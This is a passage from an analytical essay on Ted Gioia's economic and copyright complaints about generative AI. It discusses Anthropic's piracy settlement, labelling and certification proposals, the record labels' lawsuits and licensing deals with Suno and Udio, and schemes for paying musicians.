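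Gioia's supporters could use the second figure to argue that Anthropic paid little, and Anthropic's supporters could use the first to argue that it paid a lot. Neither figure measures what the books contributed. Revenue is also not profit. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) notes that Anthropic made both an operating loss and a net loss in the quarter when it took in $17 billion. The two figures differ because Anthropic sold far more, not because the books became 14 times less important in a year.

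Anthropic's payment was for piracy, and it would have faced the same claim if it had downloaded the files and never trained on them. To find out what the books were worth to a developer, it would have to train the same model with and without them and see how much less customers would pay for the version trained without them. This comparison would measure the company's gain but not the authors' losses.

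### Who else gains, and how much one book matters

Anthropic's losses are a real difficulty for Gioia because they suggest that "from creators to technology companies" is at best an incomplete description of where the value went. If an author loses $2,400 because 800 people asked a chatbot instead of buying the book, much of that money may stay with those people, who got an answer for free. The chatbot also helps people who would never have bought the book. Ferriss, for example, admits that when he meets a paywall he asks a chatbot to summarise the article. The journalist loses a possible subscriber, Ferriss saves the price of a subscription, and the AI company may lose money on the request.

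This doesn't help the journalist, and it assumes that somebody will keep writing the articles. Gioia's better argument is about the long run. In *Parasite*, Liebert (2024) quotes with approval a passage in which Gioia says that a tenth of animal species are parasites and asks what would happen if their share grew to 30%, 50% or 70%. The biology is only an analogy, but the worry is reasonable. Readers can get free summaries of a reporter's work this year, but they won't get new ones after the reporter has found other work. If chatbots do drive specialists out of writing, users will eventually lose too, and today's savings will overstate how much they gained.

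Another reply to Gioia is that his own contribution is tiny. If a developer deleted *The History of Jazz* from a large training set, probably no customer would notice. Economists usually value an input by what would be lost without it, which here is close to zero. But a developer could say this about every book in turn and pay for none of them, although deleting them all would do obvious damage. Spotify pays royalties even though losing any one song would hardly affect it.

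Authors could still make a claim together despite the point about marginal value, but it limits what each could expect. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded at least seven million pirated copies, some of them duplicates. If the company set aside 1% of its revenue, about $680 million a year at the current rate, and divided it equally among those copies, each would earn about $97 a year. An author with 12 books might get a little over $1,000. A model fine-tuned on a single author's books is an exception, because the fine-tuning depends entirely on that author's work.

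Defenders of AI companies also say, much as Alsup did, that a model learns patterns from books as readers do. The evidence on memorisation gives them some support, since most of the tested models could not reproduce most of the books. Chakrabarty and colleagues, one of whom is a professor of copyright law, reply that "humans read; AI systems copy". That distinction matters for a copyright claim, but it is only partly relevant to Gioia's economic argument, because competition reduces an author's sales whether or not anybody made a copy. Even if models learned just as readers do, authors could still lose money, and Gioia would need a separate argument that somebody owes them compensation.

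Some authors are content with the bargain. Mark Schaefer, a marketing writer, agrees with a good deal of Gioia's essay and calls himself the "poster child" for the victims it describes. He estimates he has put 20 million words online and has "never received one penny" from Google, social media or an AI company. He is still grateful, because giving his work away built an audience, which has earned him millions of dollars through 24 sources of income. He advises other creators to grieve for the days when the work itself paid, and then get over it.

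This advice is sensible for someone who sells keynote speeches, but less useful to a scholar whose main product is the book. It also depends on readers finding out who wrote what they are reading. Google and social media led people to Schaefer by name, but he says that what the algorithms now make of his work comes with "no attribution, no money, no customers". Later writers may therefore not be offered the exchange that made him rich. His being grateful also doesn't mean that others consent, and he could still say yes if AI companies had to ask first.

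## What Gioia proposes: disclosure, human certification and payment

The disclosure rule Gioia requested in his essay on the fake jazz book addresses the deception of buyers. He doubts it will happen "unless we force the issue". In the same essay, he is convinced that creative work will one day carry a "Certified Human" stamp. He also promises to update Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people, and thinks the update could "help us fix this mess".

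All three ideas concern scams. The last, a law for machines, looks the least useful, because it might make a chatbot announce itself, but the person who publishes the book can delete the announcement. A stamp has one advantage over a disclosure rule, because the rule depends on scammers to confess, while honest authors have good reason to apply for a stamp. Gizmodo's *Books written without AI can now receive new human authored certification* describes such a scheme, along with the hope that people will pay more for work made with care, as they do for handmade goods. If they do, a stamp would also help a little against the imitation of expertise, because someone who could ask a chatbot about Coltrane would have a reason to buy a person's book instead. But somebody has to check the applications, since whoever invented "Frank Gioia" could also falsely claim that a person wrote the book.

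It is also hard to say how much use of AI should disqualify a work from being certified as human-made. A musician who commented on The Honest Broker had put a "No AI" logo on some new CDs while using an online AI service for mastering, the final adjustment of a recording's sound. The record industry has proposed labels for songs made "entirely or in part" with AI, and Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* compares these labels to the parental advisory sticker. Because of the AI mastering, the musician's CDs might qualify for the industry's label as well as the "No AI" logo.

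Tidal has gone further and banned music made wholly by AI, the first streaming service to do so, according to WNYC's *Is AI Music Even Legal?*. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act, which sets transparency duties for AI-generated content, has been enforceable since 2 August 2026 (rawveg, 2026, *The AI Was the Conservative Part*).

To find out whether a company trained on *The History of Jazz*, Gioia would need it to disclose its training data, which is a separate demand. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary need not list individual titles. In the US, the TRAIN Act, a bill Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in 2025, would let copyright holders subpoena a developer's training records. Either kind of disclosure could help an author sue or negotiate, but neither would require the company to ask permission first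 or to pay.

By July 2025 Gioia wanted more than labels. In "The Force-Feeding of AI on an Unwilling Public", quoted in *Am I Chicken Little?* (samchasler, 2025), he calls for transparency, opt-in, liability and IP laws. If politicians won't act, he suggests voter initiatives or class actions. By "opt-in" he more likely means that users should choose before a company switches AI on than that creators should consent to training, since the essay is about customers who find AI in products they already use. Only the IP laws clearly concern creators' rights, and he does not say in the passage what they should contain.

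### Whether demand would collapse

Gioia claimed in 2024 that the AI business model rests on deception and that "Demand collapses if they're honest". In "The Force-Feeding of AI", as Patheos' *Making Us Buy AI That We Don't Want* recounts, he cites a study in which only 8% of the public would pay extra for AI. He asks whether any innovation that helped society has ever had so few willing buyers, and says everybody wanted electricity, radio and refrigerators. He argues that companies bundle AI with software people already need, charge everyone for it, and then pretend that users have embraced it.

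He has a point about bundling. When Microsoft adds its Copilot assistant to Word and raises the subscription by $3 a month, the number of people with Copilot is a poor measure of how many want it. But the 8% figure is also weak evidence of demand, because it measures willingness to pay extra, and people often want things they expect to get for free. Few would have paid for web search, yet Google made a fortune from it by charging advertisers. And 8% is not necessarily a small market. If 8% of 250 million adults paid $20 a month, sellers would take in $4.8 billion a year.

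Other surveys find less hostility. The research firm Circana asked people about AI on their devices, and a large minority, 35%, said they were not interested at all, mainly because they didn't need it, according to Tom's Hardware's *One third of consumers reject AI on their devices*.

Revenue is harder to reconcile with Gioia's claim. Anthropic's $17 billion in quarterly revenue came from customers who knew they were buying AI. Suno, which turns a typed description into a finished song, openly sells its product as an AI music generator. It reached a valuation of $5.4 billion, according to *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation*, a post on The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns against the company. A valuation reflects only what investors expect, but Suno's investors almost certainly knew the songs were made with AI.

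Gioia's claim is more plausible for the people who buy the book or hear the song. A jazz history with "written by a chatbot" on the cover would probably sell badly, and the readers who preferred AI prose in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues did not know that AI had written it. Honest labels could therefore hurt scammers a good deal while barely affecting the companies that sell them the tools. If customers could filter by these labels, Gioia would also gain a choice about AI music on Spotify and AI books on Amazon, two items on his list of things he gets no choice about.

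### The record labels sue, then sell licences

Around late June 2024, Gioia published a numbered plan for the music business to control AI. Readers' replies suggest he was counting on the major record labels. One commenter on The Honest Broker liked his ideas but thought they "won't hold, even if the majors draw that line in the sand", unless they became law. Another called the labels "the real villain" of the past 20 years. A third reported that US labels were suing AI music generators.

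Universal, Sony and Warner filed those suits that month, accusing Suno and its rival Udio of copying recordings to train their models. Both companies argue that this is fair use. Music is an especially good test of Gioia's complaint about payment because, as NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) explains, the business operated for most of the last century under the rule that anyone who wants to use a work asks permission and pays.

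Udio settled with Universal in October 2025, and Warner then dropped its own claim, according to ArtistDirect's *AI Music Platforms Suno and Udio Face Major Copyright Lawsuits* (2026). Warner settled with Suno that November and granted it a licence. On 9 September 2026, Suno released v6, the first models to result from these deals. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) lists further licences from BMG and Believe/TuneCore, and reports that Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said v6 contains no data from Universal or Sony.

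Universal and Sony don't accept that this settles the matter. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, had told *Rolling Stone* that the models learned from licensed data, user data and "the accumulation of all the learnings that have gone into it" (quoted in Boisvert, 2026, *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*), which doesn't rule out the labels' claim.

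The labels' original case against Suno covers 560 recordings. On 18 September 2026 they filed a second case over 60,202 more (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). The judge had told them to bring a parallel case instead of enlarging the first. Suno has asked for a pause in the second case until the first produces a ruling on fair use. The deadline for motions that could decide the first case is 22 June 2027 (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026), so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year.

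Two issues resemble those in the book cases. The labels accuse Suno of bypassing YouTube's "rolling cipher", a technical barrier to copying, to download their recordings. As with Anthropic's pirated library, Suno could lose on how it got the files even if training on them is fair use. The labels also rely on market dilution, the theory that Judge Chhabria favoured but the authors suing Meta failed to support. It should be easier to argue here, because Suno's songs compete for the same listeners as the recordings it was trained on, while Llama can write almost anything.

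Other rights holders are already suing. Sony has filed a second suit in New York against an AI music generator, over thousands of recordings, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir* (2026) reports that the music company Reservoir sued both companies in October over songs by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and Madonna. GEMA, the German society that collects fees for songwriters and publishers, has beaten Suno in court. Green (2026), in *Humans 1, AI 0*, calls that win historic, though it does not bind American judges.

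### Who agrees and who gets the money

Jack Conte, the musician who runs Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly, asks why AI companies pay large rights holders if the law lets them use the work for free. One reason is that lawsuits are dangerous even for a company that expects to win. At the statutory rates that Anthropic faced, the labels' second suit could cost Suno between $45 million and $9 billion, and the upper figure is well above the company's valuation. Suno also wanted more than training data. Brody said that seeing the deal as a way to license data was "the wrong way to think about this partnership", because the point was to build products in which users play with Warner's recordings. Suno would almost certainly need permission for those products, whatever a court decides about training.

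Payment is therefore not an admission that training requires a licence. But there is still something unfair about it, as Conte's question shows, because the sums depend on how much damage a rights holder can threaten, and a pianist with three albums can't threaten much.

Mike Masnick of Techdirt concludes instead that victories for the labels strengthen middlemen, not artists. So far the evidence mostly supports him. Suno's partner labels get a share of its revenue and decide how to distribute it among their artists. Neither Suno nor Warner has disclosed how many songs the licence covers or whether artists could keep theirs out of training. Only the feature that lets users play with recordings is reportedly limited to artists who opt in.

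Labels may already be able to put an artist's work into AI training without individual approval. AXS TV cites a *Billboard* report that lawyers for leading artists had learned that the general licensing clauses in common US record contracts could be read to allow this. In an open letter, a coalition of creators' groups demands the right to refuse, fair pay and transparency. The coalition also alleges that labels are making new artists sign away moral, image and personality rights without negotiation. The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* reports the letter and cites a count of 274 commercial deals between AI developers and the creative industries as of 2026.

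The American Federation of Musicians has sued Universal and Warner. According to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*, the union claims that they broke its collective agreement by licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) noted the odd result that artists are now fighting the companies that represent them. Masnick's argument is limited, though, because without the labels' suits there might be no settlement money to fight over, and a better contract or a win for the union could move some of it to the players.

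| Arrangement | Who consents | Who receives money |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in licence from each creator | The creator, before training | The creator, on agreed terms |
| Licence from a label or publisher | The company that controls the rights | The company, which then pays artists under their contracts |
| Collective licence | A society acting for its members | Members, under the society's formula |
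| Opt-out | Nobody, but creators may refuse | Nobody, unless a separate rule requires payment |

An individual opt-in comes closest to meeting Gioia's objection that nobody asked him, but it is the most expensive option to run. The 274 deals show that AI developers can negotiate with companies, but finding every session musician is much harder. A collective licence avoids that search and can pay people too obscure to bargain alone, though members who object may be unable to refuse. An opt-out costs developers little because it treats silence as consent, but it works badly for musicians who have died or who never learn that they have a choice.

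Musicians without a label can also lose the choice by accepting a website's terms. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, criticises using such terms to license people's videos and songs for training. It proposes that US states use consumer protection law to require an opt-in. This would help someone who posts music on Bandcamp but would not affect a contract between an artist and a record label.

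Some musicians are trying class actions, one of the routes Gioia suggested. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that Isbell, a Grammy winner, and several others filed a proposed class action accusing Suno of extracting and exploiting musicians' identifying attributes. Their case is closer to Gioia's complaint about impersonation than to the labels' claims over copied recordings. If it succeeds, any damages would not have to pass through a label first.

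The most ambitious payment scheme is a "transformation royalty", a small payment to an artist every time a model generates something derived from their voice, style or songs. Music Business Worldwide's *The Ghost in the Machine Wants a Cut* predicts that artists will receive such royalties within five years. One of Gioia's readers had suggested something similar in 2024, with a public database of training works and a record in each AI-generated file of whose work it drew on and in what proportion. Another reader replied that such a record is impossible, because a model blends what it learns from millions of works without tracking which ones shaped a given output. This is a serious objection for ordinary outputs, but less so when a user remixes a known recording or asks for a named singer's voice. For the rest, a fund would have to divide the money by some rough measure such as streams or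 sales, and most jazz musicians would then get very little.
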